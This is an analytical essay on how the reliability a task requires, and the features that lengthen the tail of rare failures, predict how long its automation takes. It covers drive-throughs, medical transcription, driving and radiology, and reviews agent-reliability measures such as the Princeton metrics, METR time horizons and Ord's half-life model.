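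McDonald's began testing automated drive-through ordering with IBM in 2021. The task seems simpler than any of these, with a short menu and short sentences. That year the company's chief executive said the software got about 85% of orders right at ten Chicago restaurants, and that staff had to take about one order in five. At 60 cars an hour, that would mean nine wrong orders an hour. McDonald's extended the test to more than 100 restaurants and ended it in 2024.

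Taco Bell had automated ordering in more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when the company said it was reconsidering where to use the system. In one widely shared video, a customer orders 18,000 cups of water. The system presumably transcribed the words correctly, but a cashier would have known that the order was a joke. A lower word error rate would not have helped the system recognize that.

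Customers can catch a wrong order on the screen or at the window, but correcting it holds up every car behind them. Restaurants can put a person on standby, but paying that person uses up much of the saving. Presto Automation, which sold ordering software to restaurant chains, disclosed in 2023 that remote workers helped with more than 70% of orders. Waymo's cars, by comparison, stop for remote help on roughly one ride in 50.

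Dictation and captions spread without matching human accuracy, so speech recognition doesn't need parity to be useful. Parity also doesn't guarantee usefulness, because a system can match people's average error rate and still make mistakes that nobody can catch or that take too much work to correct.

Medical notes are the hardest case because doctors can catch the mistakes but may not. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. At the 1.2% rate of invented text that Koenecke and colleagues found for speakers without aphasia, a ten-minute conversation split into ten-second segments would have about an even chance of containing at least one invention. The real rate was probably lower, because Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical speech and OpenAI's later updates helped. The errors could particularly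 misrepresent patients with speech disorders (Healthcare Brew, 2024).

*Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can usually recognise text invented during speech. They would probably notice "Thank you for watching!" in the middle of a consultation, but they could miss an invented symptom because it looks like any other symptom. Doctors also use these tools to save time, and the mammogram studies showed that people readily become less careful when software seems to have done the work.

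Turning the transcript into a polished note can make checking even harder. When Cornell and colleagues randomly deleted half the words from correct transcripts, the summaries got worse, but their fluency scores hardly changed. A fluent note hides the garbling that would alert someone reading the transcript. According to the Associated Press, Nabla's tool also deleted the original recording, so doctors had only their memory to check the note against.

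## Which features of a task predict a long delay

A doctor can dictate an email and a patient's notes with the same software. The software may make as many mistakes in the email as in the notes, but mistakes in the notes can do far more harm and are easier to miss. To predict how long a task will take to automate, we therefore need to know how much harm each failure can do as well as how often the system fails.

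### How many nines a task needs

Suppose software does a job with nobody checking it. It fails at a rate f, each failure causes a loss L, and each use gains V compared with the next best way of doing the job. Using it pays when the average loss per use is smaller than the gain:

f × L < V

The highest tolerable failure rate is V/L, so

nines needed = log₁₀(L/V)

The amounts in this table are assumptions, chosen to be roughly realistic.

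| One use | Gain | Loss per failure | Nines needed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caption for one sentence | 1 cent | 5 cents | 0.7 | 80% |
| Decision on a refund | $4 | $80 | 1.3 | 95% |
| Mile of driving | $1 | $10 million | 7 | 99.99999% |

The viewer can hear the sound as well as read the caption, so a wrong caption is only a nuisance. The refund software saves $4 of an employee's time when it works and wrongly pays out $80 when it fails. Automated driving saves the driver's wage when it works, and the loss when it fails is a death, leaving aside injuries and damage.

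With these amounts, driverless cars could kill about nine times as many people per mile as human drivers do and still pay for themselves. Human drivers complete almost 99.999999% of miles (eight nines) without a death. Koopman compares the risk of dying on any given mile to the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets. No regulator would accept nine times that risk, partly because the pedestrians who died would not have shared in the savings. Schneier notes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) that people also judge a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a person, though he expects that to change.

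The formula would require the human death rate only if each death cost the company about $92 million. That cost is plausible, since Cruise suspended its whole service after a crash that injured one person.

The number of nines required also depends on the unit of measurement. Over a ten-mile trip the gain is $10, so the cars need six nines per trip, which is the same standard as seven nines per mile.

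The threshold isn't sharp either, because customers differ in how much they gain and lose. A commenter on the online essay *What's hard about long tails* imagines a product that wins 1% of its market at a failure rate of 0.1%, half at 0.01% and nearly all at 0.001%.

Now add a reviewer who costs r per use and catches a share c of the failures. Using the software pays when

r + f × (1 − c) × L < V, so f < (V − r) / ((1 − c) × L)

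If checking a refund costs $1 and catches 80% of the mistakes, the tolerable failure rate rises from 5% to about 19%. If the same check costs $3.60, the tolerable rate falls to 2.5%. Review raises the tolerable rate only if the share of the gain it uses up is smaller than the share of mistakes it catches (r/V < c).

Someone also has to correct the mistakes that the reviewer finds, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) includes this cost along with the cost of checking. If an employee redoes each mistaken refund the reviewer finds for $4, the tolerable failure rate falls from 19% to 16%. More checking has diminishing returns, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models as c = 1 − e^(−αs), where c is the share of mistakes caught, s is the effort spent on checking and α is the reviewer's skill. If the first dollar of checking catches 80% of mistakes, a second raises that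 to 96% and a third to 99.2%. The tolerable failure rate, counting corrections, rises from 16% to 28% with the second dollar but falls to 22% with the third, so the third dollar is wasted. In practice, c can be lower because people rely on the software, as in the mammogram studies.

Paying a person to check a system's work is often cheaper than making the system accurate enough to work alone. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled 420 work tasks that involve looking at things, using accuracy requirements from a survey of workers and other experts. They found that a firm acting alone would profit from automating only about 11% of this work, measured by pay, because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Most of the saving came from automating tasks partially. The share of work worth automating rises considerably if one supplier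 can spread the development cost over many firms.

### Features that lengthen the tail

The formula gives the number of nines a task needs, but the delay also depends on how long each one takes:

delay ≈ (nines needed − nines reached so far) × years per nine

Some features of a task delay each additional nine of reliability by increasing the variety of rare situations the system must handle. The most obvious is an open-ended range of inputs. The camera in the lost-property office will keep encountering new kinds of objects long after the one in the shop has seen all 1,000 products. American postal computers could read about 99% of letters but only 80% of packages, according to The Salt Lake Tribune, presumably because packages vary more in shape and labelling.

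An operator can avoid some rare cases by limiting where the system runs or what it does, but this helps only if the limited system is still useful. A driverless taxi that serves only one district is useful to the people who live there. Software that checks chest X-rays only for a collapsed lung is less useful, because a radiologist still has to look at every X-ray for everything else.

The number of dependent steps matters because errors accumulate. If any failure ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. To be as reliable over n steps as over one, it needs about log₁₀ n extra nines of reliability per step, or two for 100 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses evidence that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The calculation is too pessimistic for a system that can notice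 a mistake and go back. Dependent steps also raise the standard for each step, but they count here towards the tail of unfamiliar situations because every step can lead into one.

People also create new unusual cases when they adapt to a system or exploit it. A spammer who finds a message that gets past a filter will send it millions of times, which turns a rare failure into a common one. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, point out that spam filters keep up partly because new email arrives quickly relative to how fast spam changes. A system that gets few examples of each new trick would have more trouble keeping up.

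### Features that raise the bar

A task also needs more nines of reliability when each failure causes a large loss, unless someone can undo the failure. If a shop can reverse a wrong $80 refund the next day, it loses only the cost of reversing it.

When errors are hard to detect, a system must be more accurate before it can be used, because reviewers will miss them too. Sometimes a simple rule catches errors with almost no effort, as with software that reads utility meters (*Towards Image-based Automatic Meter Reading in Unconstrained Scenarios*, 2020). A reading can't be lower than last month's, so the company can automatically reject many large errors, and an error in the last digit hardly changes the bill. By contrast, a missed tumour may stay hidden for a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the time an error stays undetected as part of the cost of checking.

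If a system can safely stop or defer to a person, it needs the required reliability only on the cases it keeps. The meter software got over 98% of the remaining readings right when it rejected the 5% it was least confident about, and at least 99% when it rejected 15%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the general goal as automating as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers within a set tolerance. It also shows that a stricter threshold doesn't always lower that error rate.

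Confidence scores are least useful when conditions have changed. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system whose reliability drifts, so that the same score comes to indicate a higher risk of error. Such a system may keep cases it should hand over.

Time pressure makes it harder for people to review a system's output and for the system to defer to them. A radiologist can return to a doubtful scan later, but a remote worker who needs 20 seconds to understand a street scene can't prevent a crash that is two seconds away.

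When one fault hits every copy of a system at once, the failures can overwhelm the fallback. A few stalled cars would have been a minor nuisance, but the San Francisco power cut stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars, as Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

The bar also depends on how often people fail at the same job. If a person fails at a rate h and the software would replace that person, only the additional failures count as a loss, and the condition becomes

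f < h + V/L

In the Swedish trial, two radiologists read each mammogram and together missed 26% of the cancers, so software that missed the same share would cause no additional loss. By contrast, human drivers kill someone so rarely that their death rate, h, adds only about a tenth to the tolerable death rate in the driving example.

### Scoring the five cases

The next table scores each feature 0, 1 or 2, with a higher score for a longer expected delay. Loss per failure scores 0 if the formula requires less than one nine of reliability, 1 if it requires one to three, and 2 if it requires more than three. The table covers driverless taxis, software that reads scans or takes orders on its own, and ordinary dictation, where the speaker sees the text.

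| Feature | Driving | Chest X-rays | Mammography | Dictation | Drive-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open range of inputs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less useful in a narrow domain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Many dependent steps | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| People adapt or exploit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Tail total** | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Large or permanent loss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Errors hard to detect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
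| Can't safely stop or defer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time pressure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One fault hits every copy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| People rarely fail | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bar total** | 11 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **Tail × bar** | 66 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 25 |

The last row multiplies the totals because the delay is the number of nines multiplied by the time each one takes. The result gives only a rough ordering, since the individual scores are judgements and two points may not represent twice the difficulty of one.

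Drive-through ordering scores high even though a wrong order does little harm, because the gain from automating each order is also small. If automation saves 50 cents per order and a mistake costs $5 in food and delay, a restaurant needs 90% accuracy to break even, and McDonald's had reached only about 85%. Customers also make jokes and change their minds, which makes their orders harder to interpret.

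Mammography's low score predicts a short delay, yet radiologists still read routine mammograms. In this case, rules and slow integration probably now cause more of the delay than the software's errors do, and neither is on the list of features.

Driving also doesn't fit the predicted order. It has by far the highest score, which predicts the longest delay, but driverless taxis have carried the public since 2020, while radiologists still read nearly all chest X-rays. This may be because companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on self-driving cars, an effort that a list of task features doesn't include.

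### Five early successes

A fairer test uses tasks that were not used to build the list. Machines now do much of the work of reading postal addresses and cheques, moderating social media, unlocking phones by face and translating casual text. All five tasks score 0 for dependent steps, loss of usefulness in a narrow domain and inability to defer, so the table omits those rows.

| Feature | Addresses | Cheques | Moderation | Face unlock | Translation |
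| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open range of inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| People adapt or exploit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Tail total** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Large or permanent loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors hard to detect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Time pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One fault hits every copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| People rarely fail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bar total** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
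| **Tail × bar** | 3 | 6 | 16 | 15 | 6 |

Postal reading shows how useful a system can be before it is even 90% reliable. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1% error rate on digits from American postcodes, after the network rejected about 9% of them. Reading a whole envelope is harder, because the machine also has to find the address. *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999) reports that as late as 1997, postal computers sorted only 2% of hand-addressed mail. By mid-1999 they sorted about 53%.

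New handwriting software went into use just before Christmas 1997. One of the companies that worked on it said it saved the Postal Service at least $90 million in its first year, although it was right on only 30–40% of handwritten addresses (Saldarini, 1999, *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system*). It could save money at that accuracy because the machines could reject mail they couldn't read, and people then typed in the addresses from images. A wrong guess would usually only delay a letter.

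Replacing those people took far longer. They once numbered about 32,000, according to the letter carriers' union, NALC, and worked in 55 centres. By 2024, machines could read about 99% of addresses and only one centre remained, as USPS reports in *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). That centre's staff of more than 730 still received about 2.3 million images a day. Part of the improvement came from people sending far fewer handwritten letters.

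Cheque readers followed the same pattern. Banks considered one worth buying once it read half of all cheques correctly, got no more than 1% wrong and sent the rest to human operators. A system from AT&T went into commercial use in 1993 and was reading more than 10% of American cheques by the late 1990s, according to *Object Recognition Using Deep Neural Networks* (2014). A later version read 82% of machine-printed business cheques correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. The system used an early form of the kind of network behind AlexNet, so banks were using this technology almost two decades before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

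Face unlock became common after Apple introduced it on the iPhone in 2017. If the phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can type a passcode in a few seconds. After five failed face scans the phone accepts only the passcode, so a thief can't keep trying.

Machine translation succeeded even though readers who don't know the original language can't easily detect its errors. By 2017 Facebook was producing more than 4.5 billion translations a day, according to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell. Little depends on whether a stranger's holiday post is translated correctly. Contracts need a much higher standard, so translating them has to be scored as a separate task.

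Moderation is the hardest of the five to explain with the list. Posts can be about anything, and some users work hard to get around the rules. Moderation's tail total is higher than that of chest X-rays, yet machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Mousa. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, and no workforce could read everything people upload. Those percentages don't show how many of the decisions are right, and much of the volume may be obvious spam.

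All five scores are lower than those of chest X-rays and drive-through ordering, as they should be, but the margin is small. If moderation were given one more point each for its tail and its bar, its score would be 25, the same as drive-through ordering's.

### Where the list fails

Automated share trading is a clear counterexample, because companies automated it early even though it has most of the features above. Prices react to each trade, competitors exploit weaknesses, and a fault can lose a large sum before anyone notices. According to a comment under *What's hard about long tails*, Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in American shares, made a mistake when deploying software in August 2012 that went uncorrected for about 45 minutes and ruined the company.

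Time pressure can also favour machines. In high-speed trading, it rules out human competitors as well as human reviewers, since nobody can trade by hand in a thousandth of a second. The trading firms that profited also bore most of the losses, so they could decide for themselves how much testing was enough, whereas a driverless taxi company puts other people at risk.

The contrast cases are also a weak test, because all five are well-known successes. They can be used to check whether the list predicts delays that didn't happen, but not whether it misses tasks that scored low and still took decades. Finding such a task would require a collection of forgotten failed projects.

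Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who knows that AI was slow to become reliable at reading chest X-rays can find features of the task that explain the delay. A list written before the outcome was known is more convincing. In December 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell published eight criteria for tasks suited to machine learning, including clearly defined inputs and outputs, plenty of data, clear feedback, no long chains of reasoning and a tolerance for error. Reading X-rays seemed to meet most of them. The obvious exception was tolerance for error, which Brynjolfsson and Mitchell gave no more weight than the other criteria.

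Five months later, *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) used an extended version with 23 statements to score 964 occupations. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, closely followed by undertakers. The paper warned that the scores covered only technical feasibility, not legal or organisational factors. Still, the ranking shows that when features are added up, many favourable answers can outweigh the one that matters. Multiplying the tail by the bar only partly avoids this, because the features within each total are still added. The formula for review multiplies the loss by the share of errors that go undetected, which is why undetectable errors matter in mammography but hardly matter in casual translation.

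In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI evaluation group METR tested a similar list of features by rating tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes, a changing environment or an opponent who exploits errors. Each additional kind lowered AI agents' success by about 8% compared with what the task's length predicted. But agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, so a feature that makes a task harder doesn't necessarily slow progress on it. METR also acknowledged that it chose the factors partly because it expected current models to struggle with them.

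Intuition about what makes a task hard can be wrong too. When METR gave the files in one search task meaningless names and changed the instructions to match, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but a model's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had led the model to search for a name that wasn't there.

Scores for ten tasks are far too few to estimate how much each feature matters, especially since the features overlap. Time pressure usually makes it harder to defer, and people have usually already learned to fail rarely at tasks where failures are terrible. Counting overlapping features separately may make driving look worse than it is.

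Regulators and insurers also pay most attention to tasks where failures are severe, permanent and shared by many copies of a system, so tasks that score high on these features would have long delays even if institutions caused all of the delay. Drive-through ordering is the best evidence against that explanation. A restaurant chain needs no licence to let software take orders, owns the building and the menu, and would save on wages, yet McDonald's ended its test after three years.

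## How reliable AI agents are and how fast that is changing

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. To estimate how long a job will take to automate, we need to know how many nines of reliability agents have reached and how long each additional nine takes. Most published scores don't give either figure directly, because they measure only how often an agent succeeds when it tries each task once.

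### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of booking the right flight on each independent attempt. In five attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4⁵), but only an 8% chance of succeeding every time (0.6⁵). Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k.

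Which measure is more useful depends on how easily someone can recognise a good result. A programmer with automatic tests can run an agent five times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@5 fairly measures the agent's value to her. An airline can't do this because each customer gets one booking, which has to be right.

Attempts at the same task are not really independent, since some tasks are harder than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares an agent like this with one that has an even chance of success on every task. Both would score 50% on a benchmark that tries each task once.

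| Agent | At least one success in 5 | 5 successes in 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance on every task | 97% | 3% |
| Always succeeds on a third, never on a third, even chance on the rest | 66% | 34% |

The agent in the bottom row is much easier to use. A company can find out which tasks it handles and give it only those, while nobody can predict when the other agent will fail.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites results from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, in which agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt succeeded consistently across several attempts only about 25% of the time. Gupta also tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, running each configuration twice, rewording the requests, and making some of the software tools fail.

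Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording, but 88.1% of the time when Gupta paraphrased the requests, added irrelevant details or corrected them partway through. The failure rate almost quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%, so reliability fell from one and a half nines to just under one.

The evidence on repetition is weaker. On travel tasks, success fell from 87.5% on one attempt to 75% when agents had to succeed twice in a row, but a single failure in eight runs could produce both numbers. Gupta says that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40%, which is more than the gaps in these results. The study also tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are several generations old.

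### Princeton's twelve measures

The most thorough study so far comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators want to know more about a system than how often it works. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured each in several ways, with twelve metrics in all:

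| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and a score combining the two |
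| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team used two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

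Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. In other runs, the researchers paraphrased the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and used a language model to check records of the agent's actions for broken rules.

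Over these two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. But calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

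Agents already coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but several still had trouble when someone rephrased an instruction, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. The newest models handled rephrasing somewhat better. By contrast, tool failures reduced the success of the older agents Gupta tested about as much as rephrasing did.

Consistency hardly improved. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

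Their formula for consistency may also explain part of this. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five attempts give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the researchers wanted a measure that didn't depend on accuracy. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it four times in five therefore gets a lower consistency score, although it is far more useful. Its chance of five successes in a row has risen from zero to 33%. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat while pass^k rises. Flat scores do show that many tasks are still in the middle range, where an operator can't tell in advance whether a run will work.

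Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, matters more than calibration for anyone who wants a person to take over in doubtful cases. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks a person should check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

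Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they ran each benchmark with only one kind of supporting software, and that the language model judging rule violations can be wrong. They add that other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics. The number of runs also limits the findings. Even if an agent had no serious violations in all 130 basic runs on τ-bench, the 3/n rule would show only that its rate of serious violations was below about 2.3%, and five runs of the same task provide less evidence than runs of five separate tasks. Companies have also released several stronger models since, so the study describes the trend up to mid-2026 better than the current level.

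### Time horizons

METR measures agents on a scale that still works after they score 100% on a particular test. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a large set of tasks, and records how long they take. Each agent then tries each task several times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

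To find this length, METR (2026) fits a curve for each agent, in which the success rate on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the code.

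In March 2025, the best agent had a horizon of about an hour. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time for horizons at 196 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as METR's long-run estimate.

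The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If METR overestimated every task's length by half, for example, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion and the doubling time would stay the same.

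The estimates were especially uncertain when agents neared the limit of what the old tasks could measure. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours from that suite were unreliable.

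Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the early part of METR's trend overstates how quickly AI became able to do harder tasks. This doesn't explain the recent part of the trend, because the best agents' horizons passed 30 minutes in 2025.

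### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more in practice. METR reports 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Any figure for 99% is therefore an extrapolation.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to extrapolate an agent's success rate from one task length to another. He measured task length by how long a human would take, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, just as the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample falls over time, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with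 a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p:

T × ln(1/p) / ln 2

For p = 0.99, ln(1/p) is about 0.01005 and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

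Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, divides the horizon by about ten. For an agent to gain a nine on tasks of a fixed length, its 50% horizon therefore has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about a year. When Ord wrote in 2025, the doubling time was seven months, so gaining a nine would have taken about two years.

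Ord's model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, fit the data available to him fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, and METR's March analysis implies about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are both well below what the model would predict.

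In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his assumption was probably wrong. Another researcher had fitted a model in which the risk can change during a task, and it fell in every agent tested. In this version, the success rate is

0.5^((t/T)^k)

and the horizon at success rate p is T × (ln(1/p)/ln 2)^(1/k). If k is 1, the risk is constant. For most agents k was about 0.6, which means that failures come disproportionately early. An agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. The table compares both models with METR's estimates.

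| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |

The constant-risk model is too optimistic for all three agents, and by a growing margin. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold but the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. However, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 are not good enough to establish that reliability is falling behind. METR found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be 7.8 hours and its 80% horizon would be 2 hours 20 minutes, which is close to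 what constant risk predicts.

Part of the problem is that agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

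The two models agree much less about high success rates. These are their predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours:

| Success rate | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Time to gain a nine at the present pace | 12 months | 20 months |

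The last row assumes that k stays the same while the 50% horizon keeps doubling. Ord noted that k had changed little as models improved. If developers found a way to raise k, each additional nine of reliability would come sooner.

The two-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts, so people might not have a 99.9% horizon on this scale either. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-risk model but, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, whose doubling times in its original study were 212 and 213 days. That is a reasonable guess, but similar growth at two thresholds below 90% is weak evidence about growth at 99% or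 99.9%.

Differences between tasks probably explain some of the apparent fall in risk. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible, the agent will fail early on the nearly impossible ones, and the average risk will fall over time even if the risk within each task is constant. GPT-5's results support this explanation. It attempted each task six times. If it had had an even chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64, but it did so on about a third of them. An employer who can identify those tasks in advance could get much better reliability than either model predicts for the whole set, rather than just the average.

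The same analysis put k for people at about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant risk of failure would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, or because the average combines people of different ability.

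### Beyond checkable software tasks

A 27-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't mean agents have a 27-hour horizon on other work. In 2025 METR compared horizons across several domains, including driving, for which it used data from Tesla. METR says horizons also rose exponentially in other domains, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

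Driving shows how much a horizon depends on what counts as a failure. If risk is constant, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means one failure every 39 hours on average. A car with that failure rate, driven at 25 miles per hour, would crash about every 970 miles. Human drivers go about 246,000 miles between crashes serious enough for a police report, according to the insurers' figures for 2021 to 2024. At the same speed, that gives them a 50% horizon of roughly 6,800 hours. Waymo's would be more than 21,000 hours, but it would fall below six hours, shorter than the best agents' horizon on software, if every stop for remote help counted as a failure. A 50% horizon of about a day is therefore far below the reliability people expect of a car. This doesn't show that agents are worse at their jobs than drivers, because most failed software tasks are much less serious than a crash.

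Even within AI research, agents do worse when their results can't be checked automatically. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

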